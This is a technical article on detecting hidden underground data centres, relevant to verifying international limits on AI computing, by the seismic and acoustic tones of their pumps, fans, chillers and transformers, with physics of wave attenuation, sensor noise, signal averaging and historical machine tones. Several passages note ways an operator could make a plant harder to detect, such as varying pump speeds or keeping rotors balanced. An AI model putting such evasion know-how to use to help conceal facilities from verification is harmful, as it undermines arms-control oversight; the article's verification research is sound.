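# Detecting Buried Facilities by the Vibration and Sound of Their Pumps, Chillers, Fans and Transformers

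## What a buried facility radiates and how it could be recorded

Underground facilities are cut into rock or covered with it, usually to protect what is inside from attack and keep it out of sight. *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Abarbanel et al., 1999) put their number worldwide in the hundreds. It was written for JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the US government on defence. A data centre, a hall of computers that runs around the clock, could also be built underground. Rock would hide it from satellites, but it would still have to take in power and shed heat. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer becomes heat, so a plant that draws 100 MW has to shed about 100 MW of heat for as long as it runs. It needs transformers to bring in the power, and pumps, fans and chillers (refrigeration machines that cool water) to remove the heat. These machines all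 vibrate, mostly at steady frequencies, and the vibration might be detectable from outside, through the rock or the air. Any agreement between states to limit AI computing would depend on finding undeclared data centres, and detecting these vibrations is one conceivable way to look for them.

Seismometers already record machines, usually as unwanted noise. For decades, a steam engine driving a steel press for rails produced a peak at 2 Hz (two cycles per second) in the records of the Moxa station in Germany, 16 km away, as Bormann and Wielandt report in *Seismic Signals and Noise* (2013). Templeton's *Waveforms and their power spectral density expressions*, a guide to reading seismic noise plots, lists a reservoir pump alongside storms and earthquakes. Saws in a sawmill near the NORESS array in Norway produced peaks at 6, 12 and 17 Hz in its records, but a sawmill is loud and above ground,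 and nobody was trying to hide it. Happer's panel saw "a certain appeal" in listening for the pumps and generators of buried sites. It thought that recognising an exhaust fan was of little use by itself, but that locating the fan was more useful because it could lead to the ducts and entrances.

### From the machine to the rock

No rotating machine is perfectly balanced, so the rotor pushes on its bearings once per turn, and the blades of a fan or pump add faster pulses. The mounts pass part of this force to the foundation, which pushes on the rock and produces seismic waves. The casing also shakes the air, producing sound, or infrasound below about 20 Hz, which can escape through a vent. A sensor some distance away converts the vibration or sound it receives into an electrical or optical signal, and a computer sorts the record by frequency.

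The hardest step to quantify is the fraction of a machine's vibration that passes from its foundation into the rock, which Happer and colleagues left outside the scope of their study. They estimated that 1 W of vibration entering the ground moves it at about 2.5 micrometres per second (µm/s) at a distance of 100 m, ignoring absorption. For hard rock, with a density of 2,500 kg/m³ and a wave speed of 5,000 m/s, the same energy balance gives closer to 1 µm/s. Ground velocity is proportional to the square root of power, so a machine that puts a hundredth as much power into the rock still moves it a tenth as fast.

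Gravitational-wave detectors offer some evidence, because their staff track down vibrations that could spoil a measurement. At Virgo, a surface site in Italy, *Characterization of the Virgo Seismic Environment* (2011) traced peaks in seismometer records to individual chillers and pumps, and one at 19.3 Hz to computer fans. At KAGRA, a Japanese detector at least 200 m down in gneiss, *The KAGRA underground environment and lessons for the Einstein Telescope* (Badaracco, De Rossi and colleagues, 2021) found strong extra noise between 20 and 100 Hz from a clean-room compressor, but no clear sign of it 35 m further along the tunnel. The team suspect that sound from the compressor shook the nearby floor, or the seismometer's own frame, without sending much of a wave into the rock. Very stiff rock may be hard for a machine to shake, whereas machines at surface sites sit on concrete slabs a metre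 or two thick with soil underneath. KAGRA's machines may also be quieter; the team did not know which explanation was right. If stiffness is the reason, a facility built in hard rock for strength would also send less vibration into its surroundings.

### How the waves weaken

Seismic waves fall into two broad groups, body waves and surface waves. Body waves travel through the interior of the ground in all directions. P waves, the faster kind, squeeze and stretch the rock along their line of travel, while S waves shear it from side to side. Surface waves travel along the top of the ground. The main kind here is the Rayleigh wave, which moves the surface in small ellipses that shrink with depth.

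A Rayleigh wave weakens with depth, and it weakens faster at higher frequencies. Badaracco and colleagues describe this decay with the factor exp(−2πfh/v), for depth h, frequency f and wave speed v. At a depth of 200 m and a wave speed of 3 km/s, a 0.5 Hz wave keeps about 80% of its surface amplitude, while a 20 Hz wave keeps about 0.02%. A source at a depth that a surface wave barely reaches also excites that wave only weakly. A plant under 200 m of rock should therefore radiate mainly body waves at the frequencies of its machines, while a cooling tower on the surface above it would radiate surface waves too. Burying the sensor also reduces background noise, because much of the noise from wind and traffic consists of surface waves. In one borehole that Bormann and Wielandt describe, the amplitude of 10 Hz noise was more than 50 times lower at 300 m than at the top.

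A single formula describes how either family fades with distance:

A(r) = A₀ r⁻ⁿ exp(−π f r / (Q v))

Here A(r) is the amplitude of the ground motion at distance r from the source, f is the frequency in hertz and v is the wave speed. A₀ is the strength of the source, defined as the amplitude at unit distance (1 m if r is in metres) before any absorption. A sensor 1 m from a pump would not measure A₀, because the formula only holds from about a wavelength outwards, and a 25 Hz wave in hard rock is about 200 m long.

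The exponent n describes geometric spreading, the weakening of a wave as its energy covers a growing area. A body wave from a small source spreads over a sphere, whose area grows as r². Because energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, the amplitude falls as 1/r (SEG Wiki, Society of Exploration Geophysicists), and n is 1. A surface wave spreads as a ring of circumference 2πr, so its energy per metre of ring falls as 1/r and its amplitude as 1/√r, which makes n one half (University of Alberta lecture notes, 2013). Between 1 km and 10 km, spreading alone reduces a body wave to a tenth of its amplitude and a surface wave to about a third. For sound in still, open air, n is also 1. Layers in the ground or the atmosphere can change n by bending and trapping waves, so these values are a starting point.

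The exponential term covers absorption. Menke derives it from early experiments in which the loss depended only on how many wavelengths the wave had travelled. Each wavelength multiplies the amplitude by exp(−π/Q), and a path of length r holds fr/v wavelengths. Q, the quality factor, is 2π times the energy in the wave divided by the energy it loses per cycle. A wave loses about 15% of its amplitude per wavelength at a Q of 20, which is typical of ground near the surface, and under 2% at a Q of 200. High tones fade sooner than low ones because the same path holds more of their wavelengths.

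Measured values of Q usually combine two effects. Cormier's *Seismic viscoelastic attenuation* distinguishes energy that turns to heat from energy that cracks and boundaries scatter into other directions or later arrivals. The scattered energy is effectively lost from the sharp pulse of an earthquake. But when a machine runs all day, the late arrivals overlap the tone it is still sending and may strengthen or weaken it at a given spot. Two sensors a few hundred metres apart can therefore record quite different amplitudes from the same pump.

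### What each sensor measures

Most seismic instruments are inertial, meaning they measure the ground's motion relative to a suspended mass. The simplest is the geophone. DESY's *Geophones*, a page from the German accelerator laboratory, describes its working parts as a coil and a fixed magnet. When the ground moves, the coil moves relative to the magnet and generates a voltage. That voltage is proportional to ground velocity at frequencies above the geophone's natural frequency and drops off below it. ASEG's *A beginners guide to seismic sensors*, from Australia's exploration geophysicists, compares models with natural frequencies of 2, 4.5 and 10 Hz. A broadband seismometer also measures velocity, but it holds its mass in place with electronic feedback, which lets it measure much lower frequencies. The one the KAGRA team carried along its tunnels responds evenly from 0.05 to 100 Hz. Either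 instrument can record a pump turning 25 times a second. A big, slow cooling fan is a better reason to buy a broadband seismometer because it vibrates at lower frequencies.

Infrasound sensors are in effect microphones built for low frequencies, and they measure small changes in air pressure, in pascals. The KAGRA team's microphone had an even response from 1 Hz to 10,000 Hz, and dedicated infrasound instruments can measure well below 1 Hz. Wind is their main problem because gusts also change the air pressure.

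Distributed acoustic sensing (DAS) uses an optical fibre as the sensor. An instrument at one end sends laser pulses down the fibre, and tiny irregularities in the glass scatter a little of the light back. The return time shows where the light was scattered, and a shift in its phase shows that the fibre there has stretched or shortened. DAS therefore measures strain (the change in length divided by the length) or the rate at which strain changes. *Distributed Acoustic Sensing for Environmental Monitoring, and Newtonian Noise Mitigation* (Rading, Badaracco and colleagues, 2025) describes the reading at each point as an average over a "gauge length" of fibre. The strain rate is the difference in ground velocity between the two ends of that length, divided by the length. For a long wave running along the fibre, strain is ground velocity divided by wave speed.

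DAS is attractive for its scale. In Hamburg, Rading's team got more than 19,000 sensing points from 19 km of fibre that already lay in accelerator tunnels. The readings correlated with those of neighbouring seismometers at better than 0.8 between 3 and 20 Hz, but the test signals included an earthquake and a truck built to shake the ground, and a faint steady tone is harder to detect. DAS senses strain only along the fibre's axis, according to *Acceleration and Strain-Rate Elastic Wave Equation and its Finite-Difference Solution* (2026), so a body wave coming straight up from a buried source barely registers on a horizontal cable. The fibre also has to move with the ground. *Cemented fibers as a testbed for distributed acoustic sensing (DAS)* (2026) reports that fibres cemented into the floor of Germany's Black Forest Observatory took up nearly all of the rock's strain. Cables that lay on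 the floor under sandbags had taken up significantly less. A telephone cable loose in its duct would presumably do no better than the sandbagged cables.

### Spectra, lines and decibels

Ground motion has three common measures: displacement (how far the ground moves), velocity (how fast it moves) and acceleration (how quickly the velocity changes). For a steady tone at frequency f, multiplying displacement by 2πf gives velocity, and multiplying by 2πf again gives acceleration. A figure for "vibration" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which of the three it refers to.

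A Fourier transform splits a record into sine waves, giving a spectrum that shows how much power the record has at each frequency. Random noise spreads over all frequencies, while anything that repeats at a steady rate produces a narrow peak, called a line. At the Virgo gravitational-wave detector, a line at 24.2 Hz had about 16 times as much power in one technical building as in the central building, so the source had to be in the technical building. The line's strength rose and fell every 42 minutes, and comparison with the machinery monitors showed that it came from a cold-water chiller.

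Noise needs a different measure from a line because the amount of noise in a record depends on the width of the frequency band. Power spectral density gives the noise power per hertz of bandwidth, where "power" means the mean square of the motion, not watts. The noise in a given band is the square root of the product of the density and the bandwidth.

Because these numbers span so many powers of ten, seismologists write them in decibels (dB): ten times the base-10 logarithm of a power ratio, or twenty times that of an amplitude ratio. Twenty decibels is a factor of 10 in amplitude. A decibel figure needs a reference unit, and sources use different ones. Happer and colleagues, for example, give the noise of a geophone as −50 dB relative to 1 (µm/s)² per hertz. That is 10⁻⁵ (µm/s)² per hertz, and the square root is 0.0032 µm/s, or 3.2 nanometres per second (nm/s), in a band 1 Hz wide. At 10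 Hz, where 2πf is 63, it corresponds to a displacement of 0.05 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. In metres rather than micrometres, the same noise at 10 Hz is −170 dB for velocity and −134 dB for acceleration, which most noise charts use. The quietest ground in the worldwide survey that Bormann and Wielandt reproduce is at −168 dB for acceleration at 10 Hz, so this geophone would record mostly its own noise at such a site, although most places are much noisier.

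The same arithmetic allows a comparison with DAS. The lowest DAS noise at the Black Forest Observatory was a strain of 5 parts in a trillion at 1 Hz, in a band about 0.4 Hz wide. For a wave crossing hard rock at 5,000 m/s along the fibre, that equals about 40 nm/s in a 1 Hz band, more than ten times the geophone's noise. In soft soil, where waves travel at perhaps 500 m/s, the same ground velocity strains the fibre ten times as much, so the fibre's noise is close to the geophone's. The comparison is rough because the geophone figure is for 10 to 100 Hz and the fibre figure is for 1 Hz.

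### Listening for longer, with more sensors

A Fourier transform splits a record of length T into frequency bins 1/T wide. A longer record has narrower bins, so each bin holds less noise, while a perfectly steady tone still falls into a single bin at full strength. The noise amplitude in that bin shrinks as 1/√T, so the ratio of tone to noise amplitude grows as √T. With the geophone above, the noise in one bin is 3.2 nm/s after one second, 0.32 nm/s after 100 seconds and about 0.01 nm/s after a day. Bormann and Wielandt note that, in theory, a sine wave of any size can be detected in random noise if the record is long enough. A longer record also makes the tone's line stand higher on a power-density plot, so T is needed to interpret the line's height.

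A 25 Hz tone stays in one bin for a day only if its frequency holds to about one part in two million, and motor speeds drift with load. If the speed wanders by a tenth of a percent, the tone spreads over 0.025 Hz, and once T exceeds about 40 seconds, narrower bins lose signal as well as noise. The analyst can still cut the day into some 2,000 pieces of 40 seconds and average their power spectra. Averaging smooths the noise so that a small peak becomes visible, but the smallest detectable amplitude falls only as the fourth root of the number of pieces. A day of recording therefore lowers that amplitude by a factor of about 7 compared with a single piece, whereas for a perfectly steady tone the factor would be about 46. The improvement is smaller still for a chiller that cycles on and off, like the one at Virgo.

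More sensors help in much the same way. In an array, the analyst shifts each record to allow for the wave's travel time between sensors, then adds the records together. With N sensors, the signal grows N times, while noise that is independent between sensors partly cancels and grows only √N times. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by √N in amplitude. By this rule, thirteen stations of the Gräfenberg array in Germany should gain a factor of 3.6, and combining their records revealed a French nuclear test in the Pacific that no single station showed.

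Adding sensors brings the full gain only if their noise is independent. Noise can stay similar over several kilometres below 1 Hz, and over a few tens of metres or less above 50 Hz. Sensors closer together than that record much of the same noise, so adding them gains less. If they are too far apart, the tone itself no longer matches from one sensor to the next, because it has passed through uneven rock. Wind noise is relatively easy to reduce with an array. *Low coherency of wind induced seismic noise* (2022) found that the share of motion common to a group of seismometers fell at the times of day when the individual instruments shook hardest. Another factory's pump is harder to deal with because its tone is as regular as the target's, and an array can suppress it only if it arrives from a different direction or at a different speed. The 19,000 points on a fibre share one laser, whose noise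 appears all along the cable at once, so they are not 19,000 independent sensors. The Black Forest team had to subtract this laser noise to reach its best figures.

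## The tones of pumps, chillers, fans and transformers

What a sensor could pick up depends first on how many machines there are, how fast they turn and how much force they exert. The worked examples from here on use one imaginary data centre, called the reference plant. Its computers turn 100 MW of electricity into heat in halls under 200 m of hard rock. The sizes and speeds below are plausible assumptions, and a real plant could differ from any of them.

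### A 100 MW reference plant

Water carries the heat out of the halls. One kilogram of water takes up about 4,190 joules for each degree it warms, so removing 100 MW of heat with a 10-degree rise requires 2,400 kg/s, or 2.4 m³/s. That rise is realistic, since coolant enters the newest AI servers from the chip designer NVIDIA at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C, according to the company's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. A quarter of that coolant is propylene glycol, which holds less heat than water and raises the required flow to about 2.5 m³/s.

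The pumps must supply perhaps 300 kPa of pressure to push that flow through pipes and heat exchangers. Pressure times flow is 720 kW, and pumps that are 80% efficient need 900 kW at the shaft, so the plant has six of 150 kW each. The depth adds little to the power needed, because in a closed loop the weight of the water going down balances that of the water coming up. A second set of pumps drives the loop that reaches the chips. Heat passes from that loop to the main one in cabinets that NVIDIA calls coolant distribution units. Each unit transfers 1.5 MW, so the plant needs about 70 of them, each with a pump of roughly 13 kW.

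The heat must finally go into the outside air, and designs differ in how they release it. A conventional plant uses chillers and sheds the heat in cooling towers, which evaporate some water. Chiller makers measure capacity in tons of refrigeration (3.5 kW each), and 100 MW is about 28,000 tons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Noise and Vibration Control* (2022), a design guide for military buildings, gives noise data for centrifugal chillers of up to 4,000 tons, and eight of that size would be enough. They would draw about 17 MW if each joule of electricity moved six joules of heat, and the towers would then have to shed 117 MW.

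Warmer water makes most of this unnecessary. Coolant at 45 °C or more is hotter than outdoor air almost everywhere, so it can shed its heat through dry coolers, which are large outdoor radiators. NVIDIA expects such designs to need chillers for perhaps 1% of the year in some climates. Its newest servers also have no fans (Fortune, 2026). CoolIT Systems (2026), a maker of liquid cooling equipment, argues that facilities still need cooling and are only changing how they rely on chillers. A plant may keep chillers for heat waves and leave them off the rest of the year. Older liquid-cooled servers still need air cooling for some parts, and a hidden plant might well use older hardware.

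Dry coolers need their own fans. Air holds so little heat that removing 100 MW with a 10-degree temperature rise takes about 8,700 m³ of it per second, some 3,600 times the volume of water needed to carry the same heat. With fans a metre across that move 7 m³/s each, the plant needs about 1,200. It also still needs pumps, because the water flow depends on the heat and the temperature rise, not on how warm the water is. Warm-water cooling removes the server fans and the towers and silences the chillers for most of the year, but the plant still has a lot of rotating machinery.

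Warm pipes, cables and transformers also leak perhaps 3 MW of heat into the air of the halls. Four ventilation fans, each with a 500 kg rotor, remove it by moving about 165 m³/s of air through the tunnels. Three main transformers of 80 MVA each (megavolt-amperes, close to megawatts here) supply the power, and any two of them can carry the load. Another fifty transformers, of 2.5 MVA each, are close to the computers. The pumps, chillers, ventilation fans and smaller transformers are underground, while the dry coolers or cooling towers are on the surface.

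### Pumps and fans

Induction motors drive most pumps and large fans. Their windings create a magnetic field that rotates at the mains frequency divided by the number of pole pairs, so the field in a four-pole motor rotates at 25 Hz on a 50 Hz supply and 30 Hz on a 60 Hz supply. The rotor always turns a little slower, because the field induces current in it only while the two move relative to each other. This lag, called slip, is a little over 1% at full load in a 150 kW motor and shrinks roughly in proportion to the load. A pump driven by such a motor, with four poles and a 50 Hz supply, therefore turns at about 24.7 Hz at full load and 24.85 Hz at half load. The grid frequency also varies by a few hundredths of a hertz, which shifts the speeds of all the motors connected directly to it together.

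The first line in a machine's spectrum is at the shaft rate. Further lines, called harmonics, appear at two, three and more times that rate because the vibration repeats once per turn but is not a pure sine wave.

Rotating blades also produce a tone. A blade has higher pressure on one side than on the other, so a fixed point near the rim receives a pulse each time a blade passes. ASHRAE's *Noise and Vibration Control*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, gives the blade-passing frequency as the revolutions per minute times the number of blades, divided by 60. All fans produce a tone at this frequency and its multiples, though its prominence depends on the design and the airflow. Propeller fans, the type in dry coolers and many cooling towers, have a prominent tone at a low frequency because they have few blades. Obstructions near the inlet strongly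 affect the tone.

The lowest tones would come from cooling towers. To limit noise, designers keep the blade tips to roughly 55 m/s, so a fan 8 m across turns only 2.2 times a second. With six blades, it produces an infrasonic tone at 13 Hz. The Department of Defense guide suggests assuming a blade tone in the octave around 63 Hz when the actual frequency is unknown, but that suits the smaller towers on ordinary buildings. A gearbox connects the slow fan to a four-pole motor, so the tower also produces a tone near 25 or 30 Hz. Sensors beside a reactor's cooling tower at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, have recorded fans and pumps of this kind.

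In a pump, the pulse comes when an impeller vane sweeps past the edge where the casing directs water to the outlet. The Department of Defense gives the example of a ten-blade pump at 1,800 revolutions per minute, which produces tones at 30 and 300 Hz. The reference plant's main pumps have six vanes, which puts the vane tone at 148 Hz on a 50 Hz grid. High-pressure pumps have less clearance at that edge, and their noise around the vane tone can be 5 or even 10 dB higher.

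The shaft rate is the more useful of the two for a distant seismometer because rock absorbs lower frequencies less. In rock with a Q of 200 and a wave speed of 5,000 m/s, absorption over 5 km leaves about two thirds of the amplitude at 25 Hz, a tenth at 148 Hz and 1% at 300 Hz.

### Chillers

A chiller compresses refrigerant vapour, and its tones depend mostly on the type of compressor. A centrifugal compressor uses a fast impeller to drive the vapour outwards. In the reference plant, a two-pole motor turns the impeller directly, at 49.6 Hz on a 50 Hz grid. At that speed, an impeller with 17 blades would produce a blade tone above 800 Hz, though ASHRAE describes such tones as typically not very strong. Other models use gears to turn the impeller several times faster, which adds a second shaft rate and the whine of the gear teeth. Centrifugal chillers can become noisier at 10 to 25% of capacity,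 when inlet vanes restrict the flow and make it turbulent. The turbulence raises the noise across a wide band, so it is little help in finding a tone.

A screw compressor squeezes the vapour between two meshing rotors and releases a pulse of gas each time a lobe reaches the outlet. A five-lobed rotor turning at 49.5 Hz produces a tone at about 250 Hz. ASHRAE reports very strong tones from screw compressors in the octave bands from 250 to 2,000 Hz, and resonance in the oil separator or the refrigerant pipes can make them louder. But screw chillers are small. The Department of Defense's figures for them cover 100 to 300 tons, and cooling 100 MW would take almost a hundred of the largest. A designer would probably choose centrifugal machines, which are easiest to detect through rock at their shaft rate, just below 50 or 60 Hz. Electrical interference at the nearby mains frequency often contaminates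 recordings, but a few seconds of data are enough to separate 49.6 Hz from 50 Hz.

### Transformers

A transformer has no rotor, yet it hums. Its core is a stack of steel sheets that guides the magnetic field between the windings, and steel changes length very slightly in a magnetic field, an effect called magnetostriction. To a first approximation the change depends on the square of the magnetic flux density B. On a mains supply of angular frequency ω, B = B₀ cos ωt, and so

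B² = ½ B₀² (1 + cos 2ωt)

The constant part causes no vibration. The other part oscillates at twice the mains frequency because the steel responds the same way whichever direction the field points, and the field peaks twice in every cycle. This twice-mains tone is at 100 Hz on a 50 Hz grid and 120 Hz on a 60 Hz grid. Real steel does not follow the square law exactly, so it also produces weaker lines at multiples of that frequency.

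The windings hum too. Each winding carries current through the stray magnetic field of the others, which exerts a force on it. Current and field reverse together, so the force keeps its direction and peaks twice per cycle. Ertl and Voss (2012), in *Load Noise Increase of Transformers by Load Harmonics*, show that this force is proportional to the square of the load current. The core's vibration is proportional to the square of the voltage, according to *Short-Circuited Turn Fault Diagnosis in Transformers by Using Vibration Signals*. Grid voltage hardly changes, so the core hums for as long as the transformer is on. The force on the windings drops to a quarter when the load current halves, and in principle that change could reveal how busy the computers are.

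Distorted current adds more tones. Rectifiers and variable-speed drives, which are numerous in data centres, draw current with components at multiples of the mains frequency. Ertl and Voss show that, because the force depends on the square of the current, every pair of frequencies in the current produces forces at their sum and difference. If a 50 Hz supply carries a 250 Hz component a tenth as large as the main current, the two together produce forces at 200 and 300 Hz, each a fifth as strong as the main force at 100 Hz. The 250 Hz component alone would produce a force at 500 Hz only 1% as strong as the main force. Experiments on core steel in *Magnetostrictive Properties of the Grain-Oriented Silicon Steel Sheet* also suggest that a core vibrates over a wide range of frequencies when its magnetisation is distorted or offset.

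The tone at twice the mains frequency is the steadiest the plant produces, but also one of the least distinctive. Every other transformer on the grid hums at the same frequency. Motors do too, because the magnetic pull between stator and rotor also peaks twice per mains cycle. Interference can also put a false 100 Hz line into a recording when the ground is still.

### Frequencies on 50 and 60 Hz grids

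The table gives full-load values. A variable-speed drive sets the speed of its machine, so the machine has the same lines on either grid. Tower designers choose gears to suit the fan.

| Machine | Number and size | Main lines, 50 Hz grid | Main lines, 60 Hz grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pumps (four-pole, six vanes) | 6 of 150 kW | 24.7 and 148 Hz | 29.6 and 178 Hz |
| Coolant distribution pumps (on drives, six vanes) | 70 of 13 kW | 40–50 and 240–300 Hz | same |
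| Ventilation fans (six-pole, ten blades) | 4 with 500 kg rotors | 16.5 and 165 Hz | 19.8 and 198 Hz |
| Dry-cooler fans (on drives, six blades) | 1,200 of 1 m | 15 and 90 Hz | same |
| Tower fans, conventional plant (geared, six blades) | 8 of 8 m | 2.2 and 13 Hz | same |
| Centrifugal chillers, conventional plant (two-pole) | 8 of 12.5 MW | 49.6 Hz | 59.5 Hz |
| Screw chillers, as an alternative (two-pole, five lobes) | 95 of 300 tons | 49.5 and 248 Hz | 59.4 and 297 Hz |
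| Transformers | 3 of 80 MVA, 50 of 2.5 MVA | 100, 200 and 300 Hz | 120, 240 and 360 Hz |

### The force from an unbalanced rotor

The design of a machine fixes its frequencies, but the strength of the line at the shaft rate depends largely on the rotor's balance. If the centre of mass lies a small distance e from the axis, it travels in a circle of radius e as the rotor turns. Holding a mass m on that circle at angular speed ω (2π times the shaft rate) takes a force of meω². The bearings supply it, and the rotor pushes back on them equally hard. The formula is most useful in the form

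F = m (eω) ω

because eω, the speed of the centre of mass around the axis, is the quantity that balance grades limit. These grades come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In ISO's *Mechanical vibration* (2003), grade G6.3 allows eω to be at most 6.3 mm/s. The standard recommends G6.3 for fans and pumps, and the stricter G2.5 for compressors and for most motors that turn faster than 950 revolutions per minute. Each grade is 2.5 times looser than the one below it. The successor standard, ISO's *Mechanical vibration* (2016), keeps the same principle.

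One of the ventilation fans has a 500 kg rotor that turns at 20 Hz, the speed of a six-pole motor on a 60 Hz grid if slip is ignored. Its angular speed is 125.7 radians per second. At G6.3 the offset e can be 0.05 mm, and the force is 500 × 0.0063 × 125.7, or about 400 N. This is about 8% of the rotor's weight. Because the force rotates with the shaft, the vertical and horizontal forces on the foundation each rise and fall 20 times a second.

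The formula holds when the bearings hardly move, and soft mounts under the machine pass only part of the force to the rock. The grade is an upper limit on imbalance, so a new rotor may be better balanced than its grade requires. ISO accepts the next grade up or down where the application calls for it, which gives a force of 160 N at G2.5 and 1,000 N at G16. Practice also varies for pumps, which Fabrico, a vendor of maintenance tools, lists under G2.5. An estimate based on G6.3 could therefore be wrong by a factor of 2.5 in either direction, even for a machine in good order.

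A given rotor has a fixed offset, so halving its speed cuts the force to a quarter. Between rotors of equal mass and balance grade, the faster one must have a smaller offset, so the force grows only in proportion to speed. A 500 kg chiller rotor at 49.6 Hz and G2.5 produces a force of about 390 N, almost the same as the fan. In ISO's worked example, a 3,600 kg turbine rotor at 50 Hz and G2.5 produces 2,800 N, so a power station in the area could easily be a stronger source than any single machine in the plant.

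### What the lines reveal about a machine's condition

Maintenance engineers use the same lines to find faults before a machine breaks down. They attach accelerometers to the bearings and compare each new spectrum with one recorded when the machine was in good order. Rasmech's *Equipment Vibration Analysis*, a guide from an equipment company, advises measuring in three directions at both ends of the machine, since a problem may show up along only one axis. Imbalance strengthens the line at the shaft rate, mostly in the vibration at right angles to the shaft. If the shafts of a motor and its pump are slightly misaligned, the coupling between them flexes as it turns, which typically produces a strong line at twice the shaft rate and extra motion along the shaft. Loose bolts tend to produce a long series of harmonics. Cavitation, in which bubbles form and collapse inside a pump, produces a hiss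 spread over many frequencies instead of a line.

Worn bearings produce their own frequencies. In a ball bearing with a pit in its fixed outer ring, each ball knocks as it rolls over the pit. With n balls of diameter d, whose centres lie on a circle of diameter D, the knocks come at (n/2)(1 − d/D) times the shaft rate. For nine balls and a d/D of 0.2, that is 3.6 times the shaft rate, or 89 Hz in a pump turning at 24.7 Hz. For a pit in the rotating inner ring, the minus sign becomes a plus, which gives 5.4 times, or 133 Hz. Neither is a whole multiple of the shaft rate, so an engineer can distinguish them from ordinary harmonics. But the knocks are weak and brief, and much of their energy is at thousands of hertz, which rock absorbs quickly. A seismometer kilometres away would be very unlikely to show a worn bearing, whereas imbalance and misalignment produce lower frequencies, which travel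 farther.

Fabrico calls unbalance the most common source of machine vibration, and a little dirt is enough to cause it. The G6.3 limit for the 500 kg fan is equivalent to 25 g at 1 m from the axis, which produces a force of 400 N. Another 25 g of dust at the same spot would double the force to 800 N, and cleaning the blade would reverse the increase. An operator who balances rotors, aligns shafts and replaces bearings to avoid breakdowns therefore also makes the plant harder to detect. Some vibration would remain even with perfect balance, because blade pulses and magnetic forces do not depend on balance.

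### Variable-speed drives

A variable-speed drive converts the mains supply to direct current and then back to alternating current at the frequency the operator chooses. This saves energy because a fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so at 80% speed it moves 80% of the air for about half the power. Slowing the fan also lowers the frequencies of its spectral lines and weakens them. ASHRAE estimates that a fan's noise falls by 50 times the logarithm of the speed ratio, which is 5 dB at 80% speed and 15 dB at half speed. The Department of Defense gives a smaller reduction of 8 to 10 dB for cooling towers at half speed. The imbalance force falls by 4 dB at 80% speed and 12 dB at half speed.

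For detection, drift in a line's frequency is often a bigger problem than loss of strength. If a fan slows from 20 Hz to 16 Hz over six hours as the evening cools, its shaft-rate line drifts by about 0.0002 Hz every second. A line drifting at a rate a moves by aT during a record of length T, and a longer record stops helping once this drift exceeds one frequency bin, 1/T. The limit is therefore T = 1/√a, or about 70 seconds here. If the fan has ten blades, its blade-passing tone drifts ten times as fast, so the limit for that tone is about 23 seconds.

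An analyst can undo some of this smearing if one line is strong enough to follow. Resampling the record so that every turn of the shaft has the same number of samples makes all the lines tied to that shaft sharp again. This does not help when every line is too weak to see in a short record, which is likely far from a buried plant. If the computers run at a steady load, the main pumps rarely need to change speed and should be easier to find than fans whose speed changes with the weather. But an operator could easily vary the pumps' speed to hide them.

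ASHRAE recommends drive controllers that skip speeds at which the mounts or the building would resonate, or at which another fan in the system already runs. The switching inside the drive also makes the motor vibrate. In *Discontinuous PWM Strategy with Frequency Modulation for Vibration Reduction in Asynchronous Machines* (2024), a motor on a plain 50 Hz supply produced tones at 900 and 1,800 Hz from the teeth of its core, and drives switching at an average of 750 Hz added others, including one at 1,500 Hz, where the motor resonated. These tones are useful to a technician beside the motor, but absorption over 1 km of the hard rock described above would leave only about 1% of the amplitude at 1,500 Hz.

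### Many machines at once

Similar machines rarely turn at exactly the same speed, because their loads and slips differ slightly. Two fans at 19.76 and 19.78 Hz drift in and out of step every 50 seconds, and their combined vibration rises and falls, an effect called beating. A record several minutes long can separate the two spectral lines if the speeds hold steady, while a shorter one shows a single line of changing strength. Averaged over many beats, the powers add, so the typical amplitude of N equal machines is √N times that of one. The four ventilation fans together push with about 800 newtons on average, and briefly with 1,600 newtons when all four are in step. The Department of Defense's noise formula for cooling towers also adds powers, since it uses the total fan horsepower.

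Transformers on the same grid all hum at exactly the same frequency, so their vibrations add in some places and cancel in others. This pattern stays fixed while the load is steady. At 100 Hz, a wave in hard rock is about 50 m long, so moving a seismometer by a few tens of metres could considerably change how strong a hum it records.

The combined force grows only as the square root of the number of rotors, so many small rotors produce less vibration than a few large ones of the same total mass. Each dry-cooler fan, with a rotor of perhaps 10 kg turning at 15 Hz and balanced to grade G6.3, exerts 6 N. All 1,200 together exert about 200 N, half the force of one ventilation fan, and any differences in speed spread that force over many spectral lines. The six main pumps, with rotors of 150 kg each, together exert about 360 N. Eight chillers would exert 1,100 N, more than any other group, but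 in a warm-water plant they would be off for nearly the whole year. The largest force at the shaft rate would then be the 800 N from the ventilation fans.

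## Machine tones recorded hundreds of kilometres away in Germany and Siberia

Some machines shake the ground enough to be detected hundreds of kilometres away. Since the 1960s, seismologists have found narrow, persistent spectral lines near 2 Hz in records from quiet stations in Europe, Asia and North America, and have traced some of them to industry. Two of the sources, one near the German-Czech border and one near Irkutsk in Siberia, were detectable at that range, although nobody had set out to monitor a plant in either case.

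### From a suspected pulsar to a power station

Bokelmann and Baisch (1999), in *Nature of Narrow-Band Signals at 2.083 Hz*, begin their history of these signals in 1963, when the seismologist Frantti noticed persistent narrow peaks near 2 Hz in noise spectra from various parts of the world. A year later, Walker and colleagues used specially designed analogue spectrum analysers and found sets of very narrow lines that lasted for up to several days. They suspected an industrial source because the lines started and stopped abruptly.

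*Short-Period Seismic Noise* (Douze, 1967) compared seismometers at the surface with others deep in boreholes at sites across the United States. Noise from towns and traffic faded quickly with depth, and near Dallas most of it was gone by 1,370 m. But a sharp peak with a period of 0.49 seconds (about 2.04 Hz) appeared at every site except one in Nevada. Town noise often hid the peak at the surface, but it was always clear at depth. Bokelmann and Baisch describe such lines as showing no decay down to 2,900 m, and Douze still found the peak at 5,486 m in one Texas hole.

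The simplest kind of Rayleigh wave would have died out well above that depth. Douze considered P waves rising almost vertically and higher Rayleigh modes, which can move deep rock more strongly, but his data did not show which explanation was right. The wave seemed to arrive from all directions at once. He found no common source at the surface and wondered whether the crust somehow filtered the noise, so this American peak is not a proven machine tone. The peak matters for buried machinery because if a wave moves rock at 2 km, a source at that depth can excite it.

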